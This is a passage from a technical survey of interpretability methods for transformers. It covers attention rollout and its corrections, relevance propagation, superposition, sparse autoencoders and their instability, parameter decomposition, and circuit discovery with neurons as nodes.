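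In each of those layers, κ(Â) is therefore at least one half. But Rola notes that the coefficient of a product is usually much smaller than the product of the coefficients, so a full rollout can converge faster than the coefficients of its individual layers would indicate. In transformers that Biccari and colleagues trained to predict people's age from metabolic measurements, the rows grew more alike with depth. Once the rows are nearly equal, an image model's rollout gives practically the same map for a patch of dog as for a patch of sky. Rollout leaves out the value vectors and the MLPs, so the network may still keep the vectors for the two patches distinct.

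### Drift to the first token

Models that generate text use a causal mask, which prevents each position from attending to later ones. The first token can attend only to itself, so any credit that reaches it stays there. Suppose the second position divides its attention equally between the first token and itself in every layer. Its row of Â is (0.25, 0.75), so after L layers its own token keeps 0.75^L of the credit. After 12 layers, its own token has 3% and the first token has 97%, whatever the two words are.

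Wu and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that this convergence to the first token is exponential in the number of layers and does not depend on the content. Abnar and Zuidema had expected such a bias. Their model had no mask, but they advised correcting for the number of positions each token can attend to before applying rollout to a text generator.

The speed of the drift depends on the assumed weight of one half for attention. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) replaces it with a separate weight λ_t for each layer, making the layer's matrix (1 − λ_t)I + λ_t·A_t. With λ = 0.1 in every layer, the second token in the example would keep 0.95^12, or 54%, of the credit at its own position instead of 3%. A constant λ only delays the collapse, but the paper proves that some credit survives at any depth if the weights shrink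 fast enough for their sum to stay finite.

### Vector norms and the mixing ratio

Kobayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the vectors that attention moves instead of the weights alone. Let f^h(x_j) be the value vector of position j in head h after the head's output transformation. The contribution of position j to position i is

z_(i←j) = Σ_h A^h_ij · f^h(x_j),

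and its score is the norm of this vector. A zero value vector now gets a score of zero. Because the sum over heads comes before the norm, two heads that write opposite vectors cancel, as they do in the network.

The same approach can test the assumption that attention and the residual path each carry half. If z_(i←i) also includes the residual vector, the *mixing ratio* at position i is

r_i = ‖Σ_(j≠i) z_(i←j)‖ / (‖Σ_(j≠i) z_(i←j)‖ + ‖z_(i←i)‖).

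The mixing ratio compares what arrives at a position from other positions with what was already there. Rollout in effect assumes a ratio of about 0.5. *GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) reports that Kobayashi and colleagues later measured much lower ratios. The difference compounds over layers. If we ignore information that leaves a position and returns, a ratio of 0.5 leaves 0.02% of the original token after 12 layers, while a ratio of 0.1 leaves 28%. Low ratios help explain why Brunner and colleagues could still identify most input tokens from BERT's last layer.

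Modarressi and colleagues measured how much each of rollout's assumptions hurts its results. They fine-tuned BERT on three tasks, built each layer's matrix in eight ways, and multiplied the matrices across layers as rollout does. They compared the [CLS] row of the product with the norm of gradient times embedding for each token.

| Matrix for each layer | Sentiment | Logical inference | Hate speech |
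|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | −0.11 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Weights, fixed half for the residual (standard rollout) | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Weights, measured mixing ratio | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Norms only | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Norms, fixed half for the residual | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Norms, actual residual vector | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| The same, with the first normalisation | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
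| The same, with both normalisations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

On the sentiment task, ignoring the value vectors hurt the correlation most. Replacing weights with norms while keeping the fixed half raised it by 0.72, and replacing the fixed half with the real residual raised it by another 0.25. Including both normalisation layers added little, but including only the first sharply lowered the correlation, so a more complete model of a layer can give a worse map than a simpler one. GlobEnc still leaves out most of the MLP's effect, because the MLP is non-linear and its output does not split into a sum over tokens.

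These correlations do not measure faithfulness directly. The previous section showed that the norm of gradient times embedding has no sign and depends on the choice of axes. GlobEnc's scores are also norms, which may account for some of the agreement.

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, object to norms because they ignore direction, so a long vector gets a high score even if it points away from the result. A few unusually large coordinates can also dominate the norm. Their method, ALTI, measures how close each contribution T_j is to the layer's output y:

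c_j ∝ max(0, ‖y‖₁ − ‖y − T_j‖₁),

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of the coordinates. Take contributions of 5 and −2 to a single number, so that y = 3. Norms give them 71% and 29% of the credit, while ALTI gives them 100% and 0%. ALTI no longer rewards the opposing contribution, but it treats it as irrelevant, although removing it would raise the output from 3 to 5. With contributions of 7 and −4, y is still 3, but both terms lie too far from it and get zero, leaving no credit to distribute. Such extreme cancellation is probably rare when vectors have hundreds of coordinates.

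Ferrando and colleagues tested ALTI by deleting the highest-scoring tokens and, separately, by keeping only them. ALTI did better than the gradient methods for all three models and all four datasets, by a small margin on short sentences and a larger one on long reviews.

### Weighting attention by gradients

A different correction, by Chefer and colleagues, makes the map specific to a class. Their method, often called GAE, multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight. It sets negative products to zero, averages over heads, adds the identity matrix and multiplies across layers as before. A head that has no effect on the score then gets almost no weight.

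Cui and Fan (2026), in *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE*, argue that the last step makes no sense. In a linear network, an attention weight times its gradient is the amount that one link contributes to the output. If the output is in metres, so is this product. Multiplying the products from two layers gives square metres, which GAE then adds to metres. The map therefore depends on the unit of the output. In Cui and Fan's linear example with three layers and two patches, the second patch gets 51% of the credit. By their figures, multiplying the inputs by 10,000, which only rescales the output, raises that share to 64%.

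In practice the error is usually too small to notice. On 5,000 ImageNet images, the gradient-weighted values in a base-sized vision transformer averaged 0.00002, and only 4 of 2.3 billion reached 1. Products of such small numbers are close to zero. Simply summing the [CLS] rows of all the layers gave almost the same results as GAE in a test that removed patches.

This finding explains why GAE works, but it also means that GAE hardly does what rollout is meant to do, because only the multiplication traces a mixed vector back to its sources. In the earlier example, the network copies information about a dog to a sky position, and [CLS] later reads it from there. The link from the dog to the sky position is not in the [CLS] row, so a sum of [CLS] rows omits it and highlights the sky.

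Cui and Fan's alternative uses integrated gradients to score every position at the input of each attention layer, then adds each position's scores across layers. This avoids mixing units, but a patch's total still includes its position's scores from late layers, which may reflect information from elsewhere in the image.

### Passing relevance backwards

*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) starts from the class score and distributes it backwards, one operation at a time. If an operation sums contributions z_j to a total z with relevance R, input j receives R·z_j/z. For the contributions of 5 and −2 above, an output relevance of 3 is split into 5 and −2. The opposing contribution keeps its sign, and the total is still 3. LRP propagates relevance through value vectors, MLPs and residual connections, so it needs neither a fixed half nor an average over heads.

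A sum splits naturally into its terms, but attention multiplies the attention weights by the value vectors, and both depend on the input. AttnLRP, the method Han and colleagues used to trace the "Despair" latent, gives each factor half of the relevance. The first section used the same convention to assign 1/2 to each input of x1·x2, and again nothing in the network corresponds to it. CP-LRP instead treats the attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance through the values, so it cannot assign relevance to the digit in Huang and colleagues' adding network that affected a head only by changing its attention weights.

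Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, compared the rules by how much of the class score they preserve when propagating relevance back to the input. AttnLRP's rule for computing relevance through the attention weights preserved 0.29 of the score, and CP-LRP preserved 0.82. However, AttnLRP's rule located objects better on a base-sized vision transformer.

HiLRP extends the approach to newer image transformers. Rollout is undefined for some of these, which restrict attention to small windows and merge patches between stages, because no single matrix connects all the positions. Nishankar and colleagues divide such networks into four kinds of operation: linear maps, products of two computed quantities, normalisations and rearrangements. Each kind has a rule designed to preserve the total, apart from small terms such as constants in the layers, and the rules can be chained in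 any order.

The total relevance is worth checking because normalisation can make it zero. If scaling up the whole input to a function g doesn't change its result, then Σ_j x_j · ∂g/∂x_j = 0. Multiplying inputs by gradients without a special rule for normalisation therefore gives relevances that add up to zero. The map can still peak on the object and pass a localization test. HiLRP avoids the zero total by treating the normalisation's denominator as a constant.

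The map can have the correct total and still be unfaithful, because a rule that assigned the entire class score to one arbitrary pixel would also preserve that total.

### Rollout as the network's own routing

Despite these problems, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, defend rollout. They propose that an explanation tends to be more faithful the more directly it draws on the operations behind the model's decision. In a vision transformer, attention weights help route information to [CLS], whereas Grad-CAM has to reconstruct importance from gradients. They acknowledge that the network does not average its heads or multiply its attention matrices, as rollout does.

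One study trained four kinds of network to recognise defect patterns on semiconductor wafers. It tested each importance map by setting pixels to zero in order of importance and averaging the probability of the predicted class over the whole process, so a lower score is better. Rollout on a small vision transformer scored 0.211, and Grad-CAM on the other three networks scored 0.432 to 0.525. This comparison is not very fair to Grad-CAM, whose final grid in one of those networks had only 2×2 cells, against 16×16 patches for rollout. The scores within the vision transformer are better evidence that tracing attention through all the layers helped, since Grad-CAM scored 0.492, last-layer attention 0.367 and full rollout 0.211.

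Rollout lost this advantage when Jia and colleagues blurred the pixels instead of setting them to zero. It scored 0.693, worse than the 0.559 for Grad-CAM on a residual network. On photographs of manufactured objects, with pre-trained networks, rollout had the worst score of the four pairings (0.770), although its maps overlapped most with the marked defects. On the wafers, RISE, which masks random parts of the image and does not use the network's internals, scored between 0.09 and 0.13 for all four networks. RISE probably benefits from resembling the test, since both involve removing pixels and observing the output. Even so, a method clearly did not need to use the network's routing to score well. Jia and colleagues regard closeness to the routing as a guide to which methods suit a model, not as a guarantee.

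Their principle also favours rollout's successors over rollout. Attention weights determine where a head reads, but the value vectors determine what it moves, and the residual stream determines how much difference that makes. Norm-based methods use all three from the same forward pass, and in the GlobEnc experiments they agreed far better with gradients than rollout did.

Using fewer layers can also improve rollout. Im, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Oriented Semantic Communication with Pretrained Vision Transformers*, used DeiT-Tiny, a small 12-layer model, to choose which patches of an image to send to a much larger classifier. Full rollout concentrated on the main object but accumulated noise from the early layers, while last-layer attention often marked background. Multiplying the attention matrices from only layers 7 to 12 selected the most useful patches for the larger classifier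 over most of the range they cared about.

Starting at layer 7 means treating each vector there as if it still described its own patch. This works better than also tracing the first six layers, which suggests that rollout's account of early mixing adds more error than it removes. But the experiment measured which patches help a different model, not which ones DeiT-Tiny used. The best starting layer also varied with model size (5 for DeiT-Small, 7 for the other two), so a researcher would have to search for it again in each new model.

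## Neurons and learned features as units

Attention rollout treats the vector at each position as a single quantity that the layers move and mix. To explain such a vector, a researcher has to divide it into parts. The obvious parts are its coordinates, which in an MLP are the neurons. Many neurons turned out to be polysemantic, meaning they stand for more than one property, though interpretability researchers once hoped that each would stand for only one.

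### Superposition

A common explanation for polysemantic neurons is *superposition*. A network can represent more features than it has neurons if each feature gets its own direction instead of its own neuron. Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to represent three features: "French text", "a date" and "a question". It can use three directions 120 degrees apart:

f_1 = (1, 0), f_2 = (−0.5, 0.87), f_3 = (−0.5, −0.87).

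A later layer can read a feature by taking the dot product of the activation vector with the feature's direction and setting negative results to zero. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the readings are 1, 0 and 0, the correct strengths. If the first two features are active, each with strength 1, the vector is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the layer finds the right features at half their strength. If all three are active with strength 1, they cancel and the vector is zero, just as it is when no feature is active.

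Superposition therefore works best for features that are rarely active together. If each of the three features is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together on only 0.7% of inputs.

In this example, neither neuron corresponds to a single feature. The first responds to all three features, and the second's activation rises for dates and falls for questions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) write the general hypothesis as x = Σ_j a_j f_j, where x is the activation vector, there are many more directions f_j than coordinates, and most of the strengths a_j are zero.

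Even so, neurons remain the preferred axes of an MLP. If a ReLU acts on the two neurons in the example, f_3 becomes (0, 0) and the network loses the question feature. If we first rotate all three directions by 50 degrees, the ReLU gives (0.64, 0.77), (0, 0.17) and (0.34, 0), which a later layer can tell apart. So the position of the features relative to the neurons affects what the network can compute. Neurons can also be useful units even when they are polysemantic. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that explanations of a model's behaviour can be as sparse with MLP neurons as with learned features.

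### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the directions f_j from examples of x. It computes

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc) and x̂ = b_dec + Σ_i z_i d_i,

and training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i |z_i|.

A latent's row of W_enc determines when it is active and how strongly (z_i). The latent adds z_i times its *decoder direction* d_i, a vector of length 1, to the reconstruction x̂. The function σ makes most z_i zero. In the TopK variant, σ keeps only the k largest values, so the penalty with weight λ is unnecessary. BatchTopK applies the limit across a whole batch of inputs, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent.

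The objective rewards reconstructing x accurately with few active latents, but it doesn't account for how later layers use x, so it can produce the wrong units. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six latents can reconstruct a blue square as "blue" plus "square". If the two directions are at right angles and each has strength 1, the sparsity penalty is proportional to 2. A dictionary of nine latents, one for each coloured shape, needs only one active latent of strength √2, so its penalty is proportional to √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, so training favours the nine combinations because of their lower penalty, even if the network always handles colour and shape separately.

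### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). They trained eight SAEs on the layer 8 residual stream of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents. They also used two existing SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

Their test of completeness, *SAE stitching*, inserts latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measures the reconstruction error. A latent that supplies missing information lowers the error, while one that duplicates existing latents raises it because the reconstruction then contains the same information twice. Trying every combination would take too long, so the researchers classified each larger-dictionary latent by its highest cosine similarity to any decoder direction in the smaller dictionary, calling it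 "novel" if that similarity was below 0.7 for GPT-2 or 0.4 for Gemma. They added the novel latents and used the others, in groups, to replace their counterparts in the smaller dictionary.

Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest GPT-2 SAE, 657 had no close counterpart among the 768 in the smallest. One was active on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts had a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's error was 3.29 where this latent was active and 2.70 elsewhere. The larger SAE's errors were 2.52 and 2.23, a gap about half as large. The researchers went from 768 to 12,288 latents in stages by adding and swapping latents, and both operations reduced the error on average. The error was still falling at the largest size, from 1.21 with 49,152 latents to 1.14 with 98,304.

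The smaller dictionaries are therefore incomplete, since they omit information that the activations contain. Stitching measures reconstruction, not a latent's effect on the model's output, so it does not test whether GPT-2 uses that information.

To test whether SAE latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained *meta-SAEs*, which decompose the decoder directions of another SAE instead of a network's activations. They applied one with 2,304 meta-latents to the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. On average, four meta-latents were active for each direction. The latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The latent for the Android operating system decomposed into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Given only the descriptions of the active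 meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five in 73% of 1,000 cases.

The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. So many latents in a large dictionary, like the blue squares, seem to be combinations of latents in a small one.

However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance of the decoder directions. The rest may include whatever separates Einstein from other famous German scientists. The meta-latents may not be atomic either, because they come from the same kind of sparsity objective. The decomposition describes the dictionary, so it can't show whether GPT-2 processes Einstein as one unit or as a combination when it recalls a fact about him.

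### Splitting and absorption

In *feature splitting*, a broad latent in a small dictionary becomes several narrow ones in a larger one. Leask and colleagues cite the example of a latent for base64, a code that writes binary data as letters and digits. In a larger dictionary, Bricken and colleagues found separate latents for the letters, the digits and text encoded in base64.

*A is for Absorption* (2024) introduced a test for feature splitting that uses the first letters of words. As *Tree SAE* (2026) describes it, a probe selects the latents that best identify words beginning with a given letter, such as L. The feature counts as split if adding another latent raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. The F1 score accounts for both false alarms and missed cases.

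*Feature absorption* also appeared in this task. A latent may seem to detect words that begin with L but fail on "lion", because a latent for "lion" also encodes the first letter. The sparsity objective encourages this. If g is the direction for "begins with L" and s is whatever else is specific to "lion", a dictionary with separate latents for g and s needs both to reconstruct g + s. If the "lion" latent points along g + s instead, it can reconstruct the sum equally well alone, and the general latent can stay off.

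In the public Gemma Scope SAEs, the precision and recall of first-letter latents varied widely, and no SAE matched a linear probe trained directly on the task. In a case study, an absorbing latent affected the model's use of the first letter while the first-letter latent was inactive. A researcher who relied on the inactive latent would wrongly conclude that the model had not represented the letter. A probe can still find this information in the activations, so the error comes from the SAE's latents. Tuning the SAE's settings reduced absorption but did not remove it.

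Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for such gaps without a fixed list of concepts. They showed a language model examples of text that activated a latent, had it write ten similar texts, and counted how many of these activated the latent. In a Gemma Scope dictionary with a million latents, most of the latents they tested did well. But of 1,347 latents with high interpretability scores, 82 activated on at most half of the new texts, and 23 of those on at most a fifth.

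In a blind comparison, people rated 79% of the new texts that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of other real examples, so the quality of the new texts doesn't explain the failures. Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, across seven kinds of SAE. These results cover only fairly common latents that still respond to short excerpts, a restriction that excluded 79% of latents at the largest dictionary size. Even so, they show that a coherent set of top examples doesn't guarantee that a latent responds to every case of the property those examples share.

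### Different random seeds

SAEs of the same size can also differ. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the sixth MLP of Pythia 160M. The SAEs saw the same data in the same order, and only their random starting weights differed. The researchers paired the latents one to one to maximise their average similarity, and counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder both matched the same counterpart with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

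Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained with different random seeds learn partly different features. In one comparison, only 42% of the latents were shared, and for SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, 30% were. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in an average SAE had no match in any of the other eight. Many of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret, so a single training run misses some features that a person would find meaningful. The shared fraction was lower for larger SAEs and rose with longer training. It was also higher for SAEs with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty than for TopK SAEs.

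Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on layer 7 of GPT-2. On average, a latent reappeared in 75% of the other runs. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 42%, because they compared only decoder directions and used a different model and a smaller dictionary. Most latents reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable latents were active less often and tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation.

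The unstable latents also mattered less. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one, to roughly compensate for how rarely the unstable ones were active. Removing the stable latents still did much more damage to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions from the reconstructed activations.

Together, the unstable latents occupied a similar region of activation space in every run. Leask and colleagues suggest this could happen in cases like one from earlier work, which found that GPT-2's reconstructed activations for the days of the week form a circle. No pair of axes in the plane of a circle is more correct than another, so two runs can learn different directions that describe the plane equally well. In that case, the plane is a better candidate for the network's unit than either run's latents. The evidence for a common region is moderate. The unstable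 directions had an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space, and regions that large overlap considerably by chance, but a classifier that recognised the unstable directions of one run worked almost as well on another.

### SAEs with random parts

Researchers often judge an SAE by how well it reconstructs activations and how easily people or language models can interpret its latents. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether an SAE that scores well on these measures has found the right features. They generated artificial activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known directions, with an average of 20 active at a time, and gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and sparsity.

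When all the features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and the hierarchical Matryoshka variant recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200 features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the others recovered 7–9%, nearly all of which were among the most common.

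For real activations, where nobody knows the true features, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with versions in which some parts stayed at or near their random starting values. They used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 73,728 latents. One version froze the decoder directions, and another froze the encoder. A "soft-frozen" version let each decoder direction move but kept its cosine similarity with its starting point at 0.8 or higher.

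The soft-frozen SAEs came close to the trained ones. With JumpReLU, they explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for the trained SAEs. With BatchTopK, their average interpretability score was 0.88, compared with 0.90. They did at least as well as the trained SAEs in a causal editing test, which changes one fact about a subject, such as the country a city is in, and checks that other facts stay the same.

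But a direction can turn 37 degrees and still have a similarity of 0.8 with its starting position. If it starts at a right angle to a feature, that turn can bring it to a similarity of 0.6 with the feature, so the soft-frozen SAEs could learn a good deal. The fully frozen SAEs are a stricter comparison, and they did worse on most measures. They explained 58–60% of the variance and scored about 0.6 on causal editing, where a trained SAE scored 0.72–0.74. The exception was a test that used a single latent to classify text by topic or sentiment. A frozen decoder matched the trained SAE at 0.70, and a frozen encoder scored 0.65. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will match a topic by chance.

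These experiments show that good scores on the usual tests are weak evidence that an SAE has found a network's features. They do not show that trained SAEs are no better than random ones. Korznikov and colleagues present the results as a criticism of the evaluation methods, and they recommend the frozen versions as a baseline that any new kind of SAE should beat.

### Which latents carry the activation

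Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, start from the purpose of a dictionary. If explanations are to assign importance to latents, the latents should be *atomic interpretable units*, ideally matching human concepts one to one. From this, they derive five requirements:

- Different latents represent different concepts.
- No concept is missing.
- Each latent represents one concept.
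- Every latent is active on some inputs.
- Few latents are active on any one input.

Most evaluations weight all latents equally when averaging, although some latents are far more active than others. Zhang and Wang therefore rank latents by *dominance*, their average share of the total activation, |z_i| / Σ_j |z_j|. In the median SAE, the ten most frequently active latents accounted for 7.8% of the activation, and in some SAEs they accounted for over 30%.

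To test whether a latent represents one concept, a language model described it and then used the description to rank three texts by how strongly they activated the latent. Across more than 600 SAEs, the model ranked all three texts correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest. The difference is small and was absent in two of the seven kinds of SAE. Redundancy differed more. In the median SAE, latents in the dominant quarter belonged to 1.64 times as many pairs with nearly parallel decoder directions as the average latent did.

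In one pair of latents from an SAE for Pythia 160M, one was active on "the" and the other on possessives such as "my" and "whose". The latents were active 316 and 57 times respectively, but only 7 times together. When Zhang and Wang added each latent's decoder direction to the model's activations, the effects on the output were almost the same, with a cosine similarity of 0.94. They call this *feature sharding*. An explanation that cites the "possessive" latent describes when that latent is active in the SAE, but the model responds to what the two latents have in common.

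Zhang and Wang describe dominant latents as the ones that contribute most to the model's computation. But dominance measures only a latent's share of the SAE's own activation, and a large activation may have no effect on later layers. The sharding example is better evidence about the network because it includes an intervention.

### Directions and steps of an algorithm

Even a perfect dictionary might not reveal the network's algorithm. Researchers encountered this problem in a small transformer trained on modular addition, which adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed number, as on a clock. The network represents a number a by values such as cos(wa) and sin(wa), its coordinates on a circle. It can then add by using products of these values, because

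cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb).

In the first analysis, the researchers ran every possible input and concluded that the MLP multiplies the values, but they did not explain how. A later hypothesis was that it approximates two squares with straight segments and subtracts one from the other, since (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4 = xy. Further work found that the neurons jointly approximate a trigonometric integral that has the right value. The directions for the sines and cosines were the same in all three accounts, but knowing these directions did not tell the researchers how the MLP used them.

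*The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* accepts the weak hypothesis that networks represent many features as directions, but questions the strong version, that they represent all or nearly all features this way. People often add to the strong version that each direction has a meaning we can understand in isolation. A program's loop counter is a counterexample to this added claim. It is a real variable with a clear role, but it matches no property of the input or output, so examples of when it is active would be hard to interpret.

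Some knowledge may not correspond to any direction. A chess program can follow the rule for moving a knight without storing that rule anywhere, because its parts together produce legal moves. When AlphaZero chooses a move after a long search, the reasons may not be represented anywhere in the system. Even when a direction exists, it can be unclear what it represents. For example, finding one that is active on Arabic text does not show whether the network recognises the alphabet or the grammar.

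Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, argue that because SAEs and similar methods model only activations, they reveal much about the structure of the data but less about the model's computation.

The usual reply is that latents can be useful without being unique. Paulo and Belrose regard an SAE's features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition", and Leask and colleagues advise trying several dictionary sizes for each task. The nine latents for coloured shapes divide the inputs into cases. If the network treats all blue squares alike, a researcher can study that case without knowing whether the network combines colour and shape. The description fails on a new case, such as a yellow square, because the dictionary has no latent for it.

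The reply works better for some purposes than others. If changing a latent reliably changes a model's answer, another SAE without that latent doesn't refute the finding. But if someone searches a dictionary for signs of deception, finds none and declares the model safe, that conclusion assumes that the dictionary is complete and that every relevant property has an interpretable direction. The experiments on size and seeds are evidence against the first assumption, and the loop counter and the chess program are evidence against the second.

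### Decomposing the parameters

Parameter decomposition looks for units in the network's weights instead of its activations. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) describes the aim as finding simple components that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed for any one input. According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), the first such method divided a network's weights into components and kept the few with the highest attribution on each input. Since each component was as large as the network itself, later methods have used smaller parts. They write each weight matrix as

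W ≈ Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ.

Each term, called a *subcomponent*, reads the activation along one direction, V_c, and writes along another, U_c. The matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

VPD, the method in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, trains a second network to predict how important each subcomponent is at each position, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing any combination of the unimportant subcomponents, wholly or partly, should leave the output unchanged. During training, an adversary searches for removals that change the output.

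A decomposition must give the right output whether the parts it calls unimportant are present or absent. This requirement is meant to prevent splitting. Suppose a layer computes y = x with a single weight of 1. A spurious decomposition could split that weight into 1, 1 and −1, and call the first important only on English text, the second only on French and the third never. The three add up to the correct weight, and on English text the first alone gives the right output. But if the second also stays on, the output is 2x, so the decomposition fails.

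The researchers applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Of 38,912 available subcomponents, about 10,000 were in use, with an average of 205 at each position. When they repeated the training with half to four times as many available, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 by a stricter count. They also trained transcoders, relatives of SAEs that predict an MLP's output from its input. The transcoders used nearly all their latents whether they had 4,000 or 32,000. VPD therefore seems to avoid one form of dependence on dictionary size.

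Its subcomponents were about as interpretable as the transcoders' latents. In the attention layers, most of them spanned several heads, including those that make the model attend to the previous token.

The decomposition is still approximate. With some or all of the unimportant parts removed, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after only 8–27% of its training. The adversary could also make the output very different from the original's. The KL divergence between them was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160. Some subcomponents took part in two unrelated computations, one when the activation along V_c was positive and the other when it was negative.

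The researchers also found a subcomponent that was active on the first character of emoticons and manually changed its write direction to make the model predict the "o" of a surprised face. The edit worked, which supports their interpretation of the subcomponent. But they had chosen a favourable case, and ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects.

In their announcement of the work, the researchers say that parameter decomposition is more or less ready for larger models. Even if it scales, it decomposes only the linear maps between activations. An MLP's subcomponents still interact through the nonlinearity at its neurons, and the researchers have only preliminary results on those interactions. A full account of an MLP's algorithm therefore has to include its neurons.

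## Circuits and the choice of nodes, positions and examples

A circuit explains a behaviour by several parts and the connections between them. To find one, a researcher has to decide what counts as a part, whether to treat a part separately at each position, and whether to combine results from different examples. Most automatic methods follow the same steps:

1. Choose the nodes, such as attention heads or neurons, and the edges that may connect them.
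2. Collect pairs of clean and corrupted inputs that call for different answers.
3. Score each node or edge by how much patching it would change the output.
4. Keep the highest-scoring ones as the circuit.
5. Disable everything else and check that the behaviour survives.

Patching every edge separately takes too long in a large model, so *edge attribution patching* (EAP) estimates the effects from gradients. Its score for the edge from node u to node v is

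g(u→v) = (z*_u − z_u) · ∇_v M,

where z_u and z*_u are the outputs of u on the clean and the corrupted input. M is a measure of the model's answer, usually the right answer's score minus a wrong one's, and ∇_v M is its gradient at the input of v. The estimate treats the network as linear, which introduces errors of its own.

For the last step, circuit researchers use a narrower definition of faithfulness. Let m(C) be the average of M when only the circuit C works normally and every other node stays fixed at its mean value. Then

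F(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(all) − m(∅)),

where ∅ is the empty circuit and "all" is the intact network. *Completeness* applies the same formula to everything outside the circuit. A good circuit has a faithfulness near 1 and a completeness near 0. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software library, combines thirteen discovery algorithms and six diagnostics in one workflow, but its users still have to choose the units.

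### Neurons as nodes

The first circuits in language models used whole heads and MLP layers as nodes. Later ones used learned features, because single neurons seemed to mix too many concepts to give small circuits. Arora and colleagues tested this belief on Llama 3.1 8B and found neuron circuits as sparse as SAE circuits. The model had to continue phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" rather than "has". For each of four sentence types, they ranked the nodes on 300 pairs of inputs, kept the highest-ranked ones, and tested the resulting circuit on 40 other pairs. They counted a neuron at two positions as two nodes.

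Circuit size depended heavily on where the neurons were measured. An MLP computes one activation per neuron, then multiplies these activations by a matrix to produce the output that it adds to the residual stream. Earlier comparisons had treated the coordinates of this output as neurons, although these are not preferred axes. Circuits built from the activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the output coordinates. Some of the evidence against neurons had therefore come from tests of output coordinates rather than neuron activations.

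With integrated gradients as the scoring method, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits. The gap closed when Arora and colleagues switched to *relevance patching* (RelP), which applies rules from layer-wise relevance propagation to the gradient. With RelP, circuits of about 200 neurons were nearly perfectly faithful and complete. The connections were less sparse, and reaching 80% faithfulness took about 100,000 edges among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, far too many for a person to read.

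Arora and colleagues also repeated a case study by Lindsey and colleagues, who had used learned features to trace how a different model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, automatic tracing returned 257 neurons. Arora's team picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". These matched the groups in the earlier study. Rescaling a group's activations changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". For example, suppressing "Texas" made the model name the capitals of other states.

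The match is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers selected the 23 neurons partly for their descriptions and chose a rescaling factor for each group. Stronger evidence comes from a test on all 50 questions in the dataset, where rescaling a single "say a capital" neuron could change the answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

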